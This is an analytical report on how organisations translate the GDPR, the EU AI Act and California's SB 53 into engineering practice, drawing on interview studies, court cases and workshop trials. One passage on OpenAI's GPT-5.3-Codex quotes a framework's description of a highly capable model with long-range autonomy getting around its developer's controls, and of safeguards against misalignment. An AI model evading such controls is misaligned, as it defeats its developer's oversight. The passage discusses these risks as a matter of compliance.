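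Most participants found a defined compliance process "freeing", in Kempe and Massey's word, because they no longer had to worry about having broken a rule they didn't know. This picture is probably too favourable, since most participants came from the researchers' professional contacts and some answered as if they were speaking to a regulator. One manager recalled a certification with about 300 criteria and called it "overkill". At Ericsson, everyone complained that compliance work got too little time. Both accounts can be true, because a review can reassure a developer even if preparing for it takes time that a product manager would rather spend on features.

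One developer was happy to leave regulation to the reviewers and have them "just tell me what to do". Kempe and Massey call this attitude deeply problematic, because engineers have a professional duty to know the rules that apply to their work. That seems a little harsh on a developer in a company with hundreds of rules. But reviewers depend on developers for facts about the product, and a developer who has stopped thinking about the law is less likely to mention, for example, that a cache keeps deleted data for three days.

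A check at the end also comes too late to change a design easily. Four participants from larger companies described compliance work at every stage, so that the final review mostly confirmed what specialists and developers had already agreed. When the GDPR arrived, one company set up task forces whose members studied the law, listed the steps for each product team and approved the results. Most companies can't afford that many specialists.

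### Wikis that go out of date

A company that has interpreted a law needs to store the result where people will find it. In *We Are Not There Yet*, von Davier, Kollnig and colleagues (2023) questioned eight people who worked on data protection compliance, six in interviews and two through an online form. Two were data protection officers or associate data protection officers, and the others included a project manager and the founder of a software company. All eight struggled with knowledge management, or organising, sharing and updating what an organisation knows.

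Their organisations had wikis, which are internal websites that employees can edit, and large document stores. The founder's company had used one such store for perhaps 20 years, but "things get out of date".

An outdated guidance page can do more harm than a missing one, because a developer who finds an answer has no reason to ask somebody. For example, a page from 2019 might say that the company can send personal data to any US firm certified under the Privacy Shield, an arrangement that the EU Court of Justice struck down in 2020.

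Von Davier and colleagues compare current tools to a bank vault, which keeps whatever people put in it, and call for software that works more like an asset manager and points out what has become unusable. Software can flag a page that nobody has edited for two years, but somebody with legal knowledge still has to be responsible for each page. The law on the old page may not have changed, and a page edited last week may rest on a judgment that a higher court has since overturned. The participants also complained about unclear job descriptions, so some companies may have nobody responsible for the pages. The researchers set out to study knowledge management, which may be partly why they identified it as the underlying problem.

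Even an up-to-date page may not suit everyone who needs it. A legal and security specialist at a small company would not ask developers for their "legal basis for processing", because the developers could not give a useful answer. The specialist could instead ask why the app needs a particular field and what would stop working without it, then work out the legal basis from the reply.

### Should the centre or the teams interpret the law?

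Companies that interpret a law centrally pay for the legal analysis once and can apply the same standard everywhere. At the telecommunications company that Kosenkov and colleagues studied, interviewees said that management could not get an overall picture if each product owner took full responsibility. An interviewee at a financial company imagined a case where the company left the Accessibility Act to the teams, found the software 75% compliant, and paid to redo the rest.

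One argument for delegation is that teams know their products. The telecommunications company could not estimate costs accurately at the central level, so it had to leave this to product managers. Some laws also affect only a few products. One of the financial companies leaves the EU's rules on investment services to the business units concerned and does no central analysis. Delegation also limits the effect of mistakes. If the central unit at Ericsson misreads a deletion rule, more than 100 products may be wrong, compared with one product if a single team misreads it.

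No company in these studies used only one approach. Ericsson writes requirements centrally and reinterprets them for each product, and all three enterprises in the Accessibility Act study combined a central group with work in the units. None of the researchers compared the results of more and less centralised companies, so the arguments for either approach are not backed by measurements of compliance.

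Legal questions can sensibly be divided by whether the answer changes with the product. Whether "one month" means 30 days under the GDPR has the same answer for every product, so a central group can settle it once. Whether an app needs a customer's date of birth depends on the app, so the team has to supply the facts. The division fails if a team can't tell which kind of question it has, or has nobody to send it to. One of the financial companies was trying to solve this by finding a single contact in each area, who would pass information to colleagues and bring back their answers.

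### Who carries the knowledge?

Several jobs involve carrying legal knowledge to engineers and technical knowledge to lawyers. In small teams, product owners and other coordinators often do this in addition to their main work. Larger organisations may have more specialised roles:

| Role | What the person does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer | Advises the whole organisation, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator | May not decide why or how the organisation processes personal data |
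| Privacy champion | Raises privacy questions within a team | Often has no formal authority and may not be an expert |
| Privacy engineer | Turns privacy requirements into technical designs and coordinates reviews | Still needs someone to settle difficult legal questions |
| Legal engineer | Turns legal rules into structured logic, templates or code | The title has no settled meaning |
| AI governance officer | Keeps an inventory of AI systems, classifies them and collects documentation | Depends on other people for both the facts and the law |

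*Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (Iwaya, Babar and Rashid, 2022) describes privacy champions as key people, not necessarily privacy experts, who encourage colleagues to take privacy seriously and help them solve problems. It compares them to the "security champions" that some companies appoint. Unlike a central document, a champion who sits with the developers can notice a privacy problem that nobody would have thought to send to a lawyer. This addresses the difficulty that Horstmann and colleagues found in their laboratory study, where developers with access to an expert rarely asked whether their work complied.

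Privacy champions depend heavily on goodwill. *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law* (2026) cites an earlier interview study in which champions often struggled with a negative privacy culture, competing priorities and poor tools, and relied on informal conversations and support from managers. *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* (2022) recommends that managers reward champions with money, praise or a T-shirt. It also recommends formal privacy protocols, which would probably help more because a champion could point to a company rule when a colleague wants to skip a privacy feature. *From Regulation to Engineering* (2026) cites interviews with 30 practitioners in nine countries, which found that privacy work remained largely informal wherever leaders and team norms did not support it.

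Privacy engineers do similar work as their main job. Companies use the vaguer term "legal engineer" both for people who automate contracts and for people who model legislation. The assistants who coded parts of Australia's Copyright Act for Witt and colleagues did one version of this job, but a job title would not have given them the authority to decide what the Act's open terms mean.

### What do employers ask for?

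Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, analysed 1,143 US postings for privacy jobs, collected from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They found 22 groups of job titles. The most common was privacy counsel, with 59 postings, followed by privacy analyst, with 48. Only 28 postings were for privacy engineers.

Employers wanted people who could deal with other departments. Yener and colleagues counted 1,030 mentions of communication and 856 of collaboration, compared with 96 of the programming language Python. These counts are weak evidence that companies want go-betweens, because employers ask for communication skills in most professional jobs and the researchers had no other postings to compare with. The requirements for specific knowledge are more informative. The GDPR appeared 594 times, more often than any US law, and cloud computing appeared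 in 599 postings. Many employers seem to want someone who can discuss both the GDPR and the servers that hold the data.

The term "artificial intelligence" appeared in 51% of the postings, and 68 job titles included "AI". Some employers had extended an existing title, as in "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". Yener and colleagues conclude that companies often add AI governance to privacy jobs. They also cite a 2024 IAPP survey in which 69% of chief privacy officers reported AI oversight duties. IAPP sells training and certificates in both fields, so it has some financial interest in companies combining them.

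The postings cannot show whether combined jobs are more common than separate ones, because the researchers searched for privacy titles and would have missed most jobs in AI governance alone. They also did not search for "legal engineer". One group of postings, which the researchers labelled "Data Stewardship", may not belong in the sample, because keywords such as "fiduciary", "estate" and "insurance" suggest jobs managing family trusts. That group is only about 1% of the total, so it hardly affects the main results. Job advertisements also describe the candidates employers hope to find, and such candidates may not exist.

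### Why can't the data protection officer do all of this?

Giving one person all the legal knowledge and the authority to use it would be convenient, and a US employer can do so more or less as it likes. A company with a data protection officer (DPO) under the GDPR has less freedom, because Article 38 protects the DPO's independence. The company may not instruct the DPO on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing it, and the DPO reports directly to the highest level of management. The DPO may take on other tasks only if they do not create a conflict of interests.

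The EU Court of Justice explained what counts as a conflict in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). An employee of the chip manufacturer X-FAB chaired its works council, which represents the staff. In 2015 X-FAB and related companies also made him their DPO. In December 2017 they removed him as DPO at the request of the regional data protection authority, which considered the two positions incompatible. He sued to keep the post and won in the first two courts.

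The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not in principle bar a data protection officer (DPO) from having a second job. But a DPO may not have tasks that involve deciding the "objectives and methods" of processing personal data, because the DPO has to review those decisions independently. National courts must judge each case on its circumstances, including how the organisation is structured. The Court also allowed member states to give DPOs extra protection against dismissal, as Germany does, as long as this does not keep someone with a conflict of interests in the post.

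Four months later, the German Federal Labour Court applied this test and ruled for the company. Its press release, *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter?* (2023), explains that a works council decides which personal data to request from the employer for its legal tasks and how to process them. The chair represents the council in carrying out those decisions, so he could not reliably monitor them as DPO. The court left open whether an ordinary council member could be a DPO.

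If chairing a works council is too close to the decisions, many technical jobs must be too. *Two hats, many clashes*, by the law firm Matheson, gives the example of a DPO who is also chief technology officer. A product owner who decides which customer data an app collects would have the same problem. A privacy engineer is a harder case. Explaining to a team how encryption works is advice, but choosing how the company will pseudonymise its customer database looks like determining a method. If the same person then reviewed the database as DPO, they would be checking their own design.

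The test also affects who can interpret the law centrally. A DPO can tell every team what Article 25 requires, since advice is part of the job. It is less clear whether the DPO can also write compulsory design rules like Ericsson's, because such rules can determine how the company processes data. *X-FAB* does not settle this. A cautious company would let the DPO comment on draft rules but have someone else adopt them. Similarly, in AI governance, a DPO who keeps an inventory of AI systems probably has no conflict of interest, but one who approves each new use of customer data for training may be making the decisions that a DPO has to review.

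These limits are inconvenient, particularly for a small company where only one person understands both subjects. But they give the DPO a protection that the GDPR does not give the other roles. A regulatory specialist told von Davier and colleagues about having to avoid taking a very strong position against a major client's business model. A privacy engineer or champion who objects to a profitable feature may face similar pressure from a manager.

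In practice the protection is uneven. After 25 data protection authorities investigated the position of DPOs in 2023, the EDPB reported problems including conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. Most of the DPOs nevertheless said they could act independently, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). IAPP's *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance* cautions that participation may have skewed the findings. Even an independent DPO may lack the knowledge the role requires. In a 2021 Croatian survey cited by von Davier and colleagues, 82% of the DPOs said they lacked the education, knowledge or training to feel ready for the role. Such a DPO can object to a design without fear of dismissal, but will need an engineer's help to identify what is wrong with it.

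## What does AI regulation add to the difficulty?

A company that has decided who interprets the GDPR for its teams can use much the same arrangement for the AI Act, but it will face different questions. A developer who works with personal data can usually assume that the GDPR applies. Under the AI Act, somebody has to classify each system before anyone can say which requirements it must meet. If a system is high-risk, engineers have to show how it behaves, even though it may have learned much of that behaviour from data. They may also have to do so without the technical standards meant to help them interpret the law.

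### Is a staff rota high-risk?

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so a lawyer could probably tell from the sales brochure that a CV-ranking tool is high-risk. Software that draws up staff rotas is harder to classify. Annex III covers systems intended to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", so the lawyer needs to know how the software decides who works when. According to appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study from Germany, a shift planner might be low-risk if it relies on neutral information such as the expected number of customers. It could easily become high-risk if it uses information about the employees.

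Suppose a company sells such a planner to supermarkets, and its lawyer asks whether the software uses personal characteristics. An engineer could truthfully say no, because the database has no column for age, health or family status. But one of the model's 40 inputs is a "reliability" score, calculated from how often each person has clocked in late. The engineer included it to predict which shifts will be short of staff. The lawyer would count the score as individual behaviour, which probably makes the planner high-risk. The lawyer would do better to ask for a list of all the inputs, with a sentence on how the software calculates each one.

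The lawyer also needs to know how the planner produces the rota. If people wrote all the rules by hand, the planner may not be an AI system under the Act. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the Annex III areas if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and the Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which expressly mentions reliability.

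The engineers can respond to the legal answer by removing the score, and only they can say how much worse the rotas would be without it. If they keep it, they have to build automatic logs, write the technical documentation and check the training data for bias. They might find, for instance, that employees who depend on an unreliable bus get low scores and therefore fewer shifts. The appliedAI Institute cites a 2021 estimate that compliance for one product would cost a company with 50 employees between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year. Many companies would remove one of 40 inputs to avoid that cost.

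A high-risk planner also needs human oversight, and the Act requires that overseers be able to override or stop the system. *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance* (Lawo, Neifer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven AI experts in Germany, one of whom wondered whether oversight was a round-the-clock job or one for "someone who looks at a report on Mondays". If the planner produces one rota a week, a manager can check it before the staff see it. If it reassigns people within minutes of a colleague calling in sick, a weekly report comes too late for the manager to intervene. Planning the oversight therefore takes both the lawyer's knowledge of what overseers must be able to do and the engineer's knowledge of how fast the system acts.

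### How many systems are hard to classify?

People often say that companies cannot clearly classify 40% of AI systems. The figure comes from *AI Act* (2023), a study by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. With partner companies, appliedAI developed classification questions and applied them to 106 AI systems for general business functions such as marketing, accounting and human resources. It published the results in March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the Act, so it had to work from three competing drafts.

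Of the 106 systems, 42 could not be clearly classified as high-risk or low-risk. The high-risk share of the sample would be 18% if all 42 turned out to be low-risk and 58% if all turned out to be high-risk. The proportion of unclear cases varied by business function. Seven of the ten systems for accounting and finance were unclear, while nine of the ten for human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk.

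Some of the doubts were about the law. For example, the drafts did not define a "task", so appliedAI could not tell where allocating one ends and recommending one begins. Resolving others required both legal and technical knowledge, such as whether an AI system still counts as a product's safety component if a backup would prevent harm whenever the AI failed. A lawyer would have to decide whether the backup matters legally, and an engineer would have to say whether it would work.

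The 40% figure overstates how unclear the law itself was, because appliedAI worked from public descriptions of the systems. The appliedAI Institute acknowledges in the notes to its *Risk Classification Database* that missing details caused some of the unclear results. A company classifying its own product could ask its engineers for those details. The initiative also had a reason to look for doubtful cases, because it wanted the negotiators to make the criteria more precise.

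The 2026 study used the adopted Act and found far fewer unclear cases:

| | 2023 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| What it classified | 106 AI systems for business functions | 628 German AI start-ups, each by its riskiest use of AI |
| Legal text | Drafts | Adopted Act |
| Prohibited | 1 | 0 |
| High-risk | 19 | 142 |
| Lower risk | 44 | 417 |
| Unclear | 42 (40%) | 69 (11%) |

This does not show that classification has become almost four times easier. The later study counted start-ups rather than systems, so a start-up with one clearly high-risk product counts as classified even if its other products are doubtful. A language model first classified the start-ups from their websites, and legal experts then reviewed the results. The reviewers also did not apply the Article 6(3) exemption, which might have moved some systems out of the high-risk class and raised new doubts about others.

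The appliedAI Institute concludes that reliable risk classification needs both legal and technical experts, because the class often depends on details of the product and its use. Software that predicts when factory machinery will need maintenance may be low-risk, while the same method applied to wind turbines may be high-risk because they are critical infrastructure. Customers can also change the class. If an employer uses a document-analysis tool made for marketing to sort CVs, the tool may become high-risk without the engineers who built it knowing, and under Article 25 the employer can take on the duties of a provider.

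Article 6 required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft in May and invited comments until 23 June, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), calls the draft the most detailed indication so far of how regulators are likely to apply the rules, though it does not change the law. Examples should help engineers more than more definitions would, because engineers can compare their own product with the examples.

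### Why can't the engineer look it up in the code?

If a lawyer asks how a conventional rota program treats part-time staff, an engineer can look up the rule in the code. A machine-learning model may have no such rule. It contains numbers, sometimes billions of them, that training has adjusted to fit past data, so the engineer has to test the model on many cases and compare the results for part-time and full-time staff. The tests might show that part-time staff get 8% fewer of the shifts they ask for, and the lawyer then has to decide whether that is lawful.

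Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not say how large a difference is acceptable. In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the EU who work with machine-learning data or on compliance. Several said that fairness fixes rarely had clear criteria for success. A data scientist at a bank wanted to correct differences between groups but had to negotiate because, in their words, "the business still wants the model live". An engineer would struggle to win that negotiation without a threshold, which a lawyer can't sensibly set without knowing how much accuracy the model would lose.

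Testing a model for bias can itself raise a legal problem. To find out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group, engineers usually need to know who belongs to that group, and the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The AI Act allows its use for detecting and correcting bias, under strict conditions. An engineer who learned in privacy training never to collect this data may not know about the exception, and a lawyer may not know that the test requires the data.

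Deletion is also harder, because removing a customer's row from a table doesn't undo the training a model has already done on it. One data scientist asked Wang and Groth's team how to remove a person from old training data and from the features calculated from that data, when retraining may be too expensive or impossible. Whether the trained model still contains personal data is partly a legal question, and the EDPB said in a 2024 opinion that regulators should decide it case by case.

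McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, found similar concerns among 15 industry professionals in Ireland and the UK. Thirteen said explaining what AI models do was a key challenge, and ten mentioned departments that work in isolation. None of the 15 was a machine-learning engineer, so the study shows how opaque the models are to the engineers' colleagues rather than to the engineers who build them.

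### Detective work

The provider of a high-risk system has to document where the training data came from and how it prepared them. Teams in Wang and Groth's study found this kind of record the hardest to produce. One bank employee joked that reconstructing a dataset's history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". The same person spent weeks each year on a 200-page report explaining the technical work in plain language, and described justifying the fields in a model as "detective work", a phrase that appears in the paper's title.

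The teams' tools logged each version of a model and each change to the data, but not the purpose, the legal basis or how long the company could keep the data. If a developer of the rota planner adds the reliability score in version 12, such a tool will record a new input, but not that the planner may now be high-risk. A compliance employee said some teams considered themselves "free to do whatever we want" between the legal department's approval of the first design and the next major review.

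It was also unclear who was responsible for reviews. A data analyst recalled that the data team expected the legal team to review certain procedures, while "legal thought we were controlling it". Both sides wanted earlier contact. Some participants admitted that they might test a dataset of doubtful origin to see whether it improved the model, despite knowing the legal risk. A lawyer consulted after the test would have to argue against a measured improvement, which is harder than rejecting an untested idea.

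Most of the people Wang and Groth interviewed between April and December 2025 knew the GDPR well but were much less familiar with the AI Act. The study therefore mainly shows that machine learning makes older duties harder to meet. The AI Act's documentation duties will make the same gaps more visible. Wang and Groth found participants through professional networks and events, mostly in large companies, and could not check what people told them. All four of the legal and compliance staff worked in auditing.

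### Working without standards

A lawyer can explain that Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but an engineer needs to know what to measure and how. Harmonised standards are supposed to help with this. A system that follows one is also presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.

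The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these documents in 2023 and set a deadline of the end of April 2025. The bodies missed it, which was one reason the high-risk duties were postponed. The quality management standard, EN 18286, can help a company organise its compliance work, but it does not give the developers of a rota planner a method for measuring bias between part-time and full-time staff. In McCormack and colleagues' study, 11 of the 15 participants complained of a lack of AI-specific standards.

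Article 11 of the Act lets small firms provide simplified technical documentation, but only on a form that the Commission has to create, and the original Act set no deadline for it. Without the form, a start-up with six employees has to work through the same Annex IV as a large manufacturer. The appliedAI Institute is uncertain how much the Act's special provisions for small firms will save them.

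Companies have improvised in the meantime. Lawo and colleagues interviewed experts who described classifying products while they were still being designed and using flowcharts to decide whether the Act applied. The researchers also list reusing structures built for the GDPR as one solution. A flowchart is a sensible start, but its result depends on the answers people give. The engineer with the reliability score, for example, will still answer no to a question about whether the planner uses personal characteristics.

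One of Lawo and colleagues' interviewees complained that the Act requires products to be "safe" and "human-centric" without defining the terms. The complaint is partly mistaken, because "human-centric" AI is one of the aims in Article 1, while Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk systems. A lawyer could have quickly explained this. All seven interviewees were men living in Germany, and none had a legal job title. The interviews took place in July and August 2024, just as the Act entered into force, so their confusion may have more to do with how new the Act was than with its content.

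For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts, five from industry and five from universities, and then surveyed 15 professionals in early 2026. Fourteen of the 15 considered the Act at least rather important to their organisation or projects, but only one reported that their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. Six said they used documented checklists, tables or wikis to check compliance, and nobody had automated the collection of evidence. Seven spent less than ten hours a month matching legal duties to their projects and checking the result. One respondent's main difficulty was finding the capacity for this work under daily pressure to deliver.

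The five respondents who worked on high-risk systems scored 40 out of 100 on the researchers' readiness index, compared with 60 for the other ten. With so few people, the gap could easily be due to chance, or people who face the strictest duties may know better what is missing. Lai and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own networks, and a third of the participants worked in research, so the survey is a poor guide to how many companies are prepared. The researchers were also exploring demand for an AI tool to check requirements against the Act, which gave them some reason to emphasise how much people still do by hand.

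Companies in regulated industries may find the Act less of a change. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. The bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment overlapped with German rules on risk management in banks. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software company, wanted its existing auditor to add the Act's requirements to the current checklist. Such companies already employ people who turn legal duties into tests and records. A small legal technology company, by contrast, said it now had to fit an extra round of legal review into development each time. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study, but the civil society groups interviewed mostly defended the Act.

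### When a company's own policy becomes law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a different approach. It requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The company chooses the safeguards, so its engineers can describe them in their own technical terms. But once the company publishes the framework, a regulator can hold it to the wording.

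A dispute about such wording arose within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

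The disagreement concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which was published before SB 53 became law. The risks column describes how a model with High cyber capability, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could get around the company's technical controls. Long-range autonomy means, roughly, that the model can carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The next column lists safeguards, which for large-scale use inside the company include protection against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

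An engineer might reasonably read across the row and conclude that a model without the autonomy does not need the safeguards, because it cannot cause the harm. A lawyer might treat the safeguards column as the rule and find no such condition in it. OpenAI took the first view in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report published with the model. The company said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when both capabilities were present. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

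OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that its framework describes. If the stricter reading is right, the company would therefore have had difficulty showing that it had complied.

OpenAI's own reading depends on whether the model has long-range autonomy, which is a technical question. The company said it had no evidence that the model did, but also that it had no robust test and relied on substitutes and expert judgment. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not prove the model lacked the capability. OpenAI also wrote in the system card that results from simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Improved autonomy may still fall well short of the level in the framework, but a lawyer checking the document before publication would surely have asked the engineers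 about that sentence.

California's attorney general can seek penalties that may run into millions of dollars. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can word one document for regulators and let its engineers use the other for planning. The risk for the public is that companies will put their more ambitious promises in the document that is harder to enforce.

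## Does closer collaboration improve compliance?

More contact between lawyers and engineers, the obvious remedy for many of these failures, brought little improvement in either the bankruptcy experiment by Escher and colleagues or the laboratory study by Horstmann, Hong and colleagues. In both studies, the participants were strangers who worked together for a few hours. Colleagues who will keep working on the same product have more reason to listen to each other, so trials inside organisations are a fairer test, though their results are harder to measure.

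### A 90-minute workshop at a start-up

The best-documented trial took place in November 2025 at a start-up that makes AI software for training and supporting people in industrial workplaces. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) reports that none of the company's products was high-risk under the AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare in case that changed. The company was already certified under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Certification confirms that a company has policies and procedures, whereas the Act sets requirements for each system, such as what it must log, so developers at a certified company may never have heard of those requirements.

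Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer as well as the study's first author. The work had five steps:

1. Jarvers went through the parts of the Act most relevant to developers and condensed them into 14 requirements, drawing on earlier consultations with legal scholars about unclear passages. The chief technology officer helped adapt the requirements to the company.
2. At the workshop, Jarvers presented the Act and the 14 requirements.
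3. The participants split into three groups. For each requirement, a group wrote down what the company already did, what the product needed and how the company could comply.
4. All the participants together placed the resulting ideas on a chart of impact against effort, discussing each one until they agreed.
5. Afterwards the researchers turned the ideas into specific actions and agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer. The actions went into the same ticket system as the developers' other work.

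The managers would not pay for more than 90 minutes, and Jarvers fitted the workshop into a two-day planning session the company had already scheduled. The eight participants were three AI engineers, four developers and a product owner. None was a lawyer, so the trial tested whether a go-between could get developers to work on legal requirements. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when developers and lawyers work together directly.

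### Three ways developers saw the requirements

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found three patterns in how the team saw the requirements, and tracked one example of each for eight weeks:

| Pattern | Example | What the company did | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty matches a product goal | Automatic logs (Article 12) | Installed a tool that records what the AI does | About 32 hours |
| Existing practice already meets the duty | Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Checked the chatbot and wrote down the result | About 2 hours |
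| The duty looks like paperwork | Technical documentation (Article 11) | Drew diagrams of the system | About 8 hours |

The developers wanted logs anyway, because customers often described errors incompletely. Two developers installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records the inputs, outputs, timing and cost of each request to a language model. When they hit a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer gave them only one more day, because a longer delay would have put a customer's delivery at risk. They finished in time, and one engineer said they could now trace exactly what had happened.

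The company had already planned to install the tool for debugging, so it would probably have had logs without the workshop. In the workshop, the developers learned that the same logs also had a legal use. A team that keeps logs only to fix errors might delete them after two weeks to save storage, but Article 19 generally requires providers of high-risk systems to keep them for at least six months.

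Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos also identify a remaining gap. The tool recorded which customer organisation had used the system but not which person had checked its output. The provision they cite, Article 12(3)(d), applies only to systems for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so it would hardly cover industrial training software, even if that software became high-risk. A lawyer on the project could have removed this requirement from the list and spared the company the privacy problems that come with logging individual users.

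For the second example, the company examined its chatbot. The feature's name alluded to a well-known chatbot, a common AI icon appeared beside it, and an opening message warned that AI can make mistakes. The company concluded that this was enough and recorded its reasons. Unlike the duties for high-risk systems, Article 50 applies to chatbots in general, so the company would have to comply with it. The two hours were probably worthwhile, because Danske Bank's trouble over deletion rules shows that good practice does little for a company that cannot document it.

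The third example went worse. Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system's connections to users and other systems, its main building blocks, and the contents of some of those blocks. The developers saw negligible benefit beyond compliance and worried about keeping the diagrams up to date. The European Commission had also not yet published the simplified form for small companies, so nobody could tell how much more documentation the company would need.

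The developers were judging how useful the diagrams were to themselves. A lawyer who cannot read code would value them far more, as would a regulator or the special master who asked Facebook's engineers for a diagram and didn't get one. On the impact chart, technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management were all in the low-impact, high-effort corner, labelled "Money Pit". Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos observe that developers gave high ratings to requirements that helped users or developers and low ratings to those that mainly helped auditors. The result might have been different if an auditor or lawyer had been there to argue for the documentation.

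The "paperwork" pattern also combines two problems that need different remedies. The developers understood what formal risk management involved but found it rigid, since they already looked for risks whenever they tested or reviewed code. They didn't know what the law required of them on data governance, because the company uses models that other firms have trained. This second problem is a legal question that somebody has to answer, so better motivation will not help.

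### What the workshop did not achieve

After the workshop, seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for limited time and resources. Their concern was reasonable, because the workshop took 12 working hours and the three examples took another 42, and the team had fewer than ten developers and 11 more requirements left to address.

The developers did not become legal experts either. Several found the legal terms difficult even after Jarvers had simplified them, and one said that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". Each group worked on only some of the requirements, so the groups' ideas sometimes overlapped or did not fit together. Jarvers still had to translate the law for the developers and remained responsible for compliance. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge that the ideas a team likes may not satisfy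 the law, and they leave it to future research to work out how to add legal checks.

Attitudes did seem to improve. One participant now saw governance "less like a necessary evil", and another had not realised how much the team's interests had in common with the law. Four participants said they would like developers and the governance officer to decide on new requirements and implement them together. However, the participants filled in the survey immediately after the workshop, under their own names, for the colleague who had organised it. An outside researcher helped run the session and took separate notes, and Papakyriakopoulos had no connection with the company. These precautions make the results easier to interpret, but participants may still have given polite answers to a colleague. The researchers acknowledge that the change in attitude may not last.

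### Six experts and two rights

Lawyers did take part in RegCheck, the Luxembourg project on financial apps and the GDPR. Its six experts were two specialists in requirements engineering and compliance, one in legal informatics (the study of how computers can represent and process law), and three people with legal backgrounds, including a banking lawyer who had worked as a data protection officer. Siclari and colleagues describe how the group learned to work together, mostly by trial and error.

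The group began with its goals. Everyone wanted software that complies with the law and keeps up with legal changes, but legal scholars build careers on law journal articles, while software engineers rely more on conference papers. The group therefore had to agree early about who would publish what. Companies have a similar problem if managers reward lawyers for avoiding trouble and engineers for releasing on time, though companies may be less willing to discuss it.

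The experts then compared vocabularies. The engineers did not automatically see the difference between a "right" and a "principle" in the GDPR. The lawyers had to learn that engineers distinguish verification from validation, which checks whether software serves its users' needs. A banking app that sends customers their data on time would pass verification but could fail validation if most customers could not open the file.

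"Compliance" itself has two meanings. Under a formal approach, a lawyer compares the software with the rules and gives more weight to a statute or judgment than to a regulator's guideline. Under a risk-based approach, the lawyer also considers how likely a fine is and how large it might be. RegCheck takes the formal approach, but a company's board might well prefer the risk-based one. An engineer who hears that a feature is "compliant enough" should therefore ask which meaning the lawyer has in mind.

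The lawyers wrote in Microsoft Word and the engineers in LaTeX, a system in which writers type formatting commands into the text. The engineers trained the lawyers to use an online LaTeX editor, but each side could keep its usual program as long as the other could open the files.

The group originally planned to cover the whole GDPR but soon realised that it could not extract all the requirements by hand within a few months. It limited itself to people's rights and then to just two of them, access to one's data and portability, which lets people take their data to another service. It chose these two for legal and technical reasons: people can hardly correct or delete data that they haven't seen, and both rights are specific enough to turn into functions of an app. The group's experience suggests that one lawyer and one product owner would struggle to cover the entire regulation in a quarter.

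To extract the requirements, the legal scholars first analysed the articles, judgments and guidelines. The group studied examples from earlier projects and drafted some requirements together, so that everybody knew what the result should look like. They wrote in ordinary sentences and linked each requirement to its legal source. Finally, the legal scholars and the legal informatics specialist reworded statements of what a person is entitled to as statements of what the system must do, and restrictions on rights as conditions that the system must check first.

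The group postponed the difficult problem of how the requirements affect each other. Legal rules have exceptions and sometimes override other rules, but RegCheck's first list treated each requirement as independent. The lawyers found this hard to accept, and the bankruptcy experiment supports their concern. Most of the tools in that experiment went wrong over how one kind of debt affected another, so software can get the law wrong even when each requirement on the list is correct.

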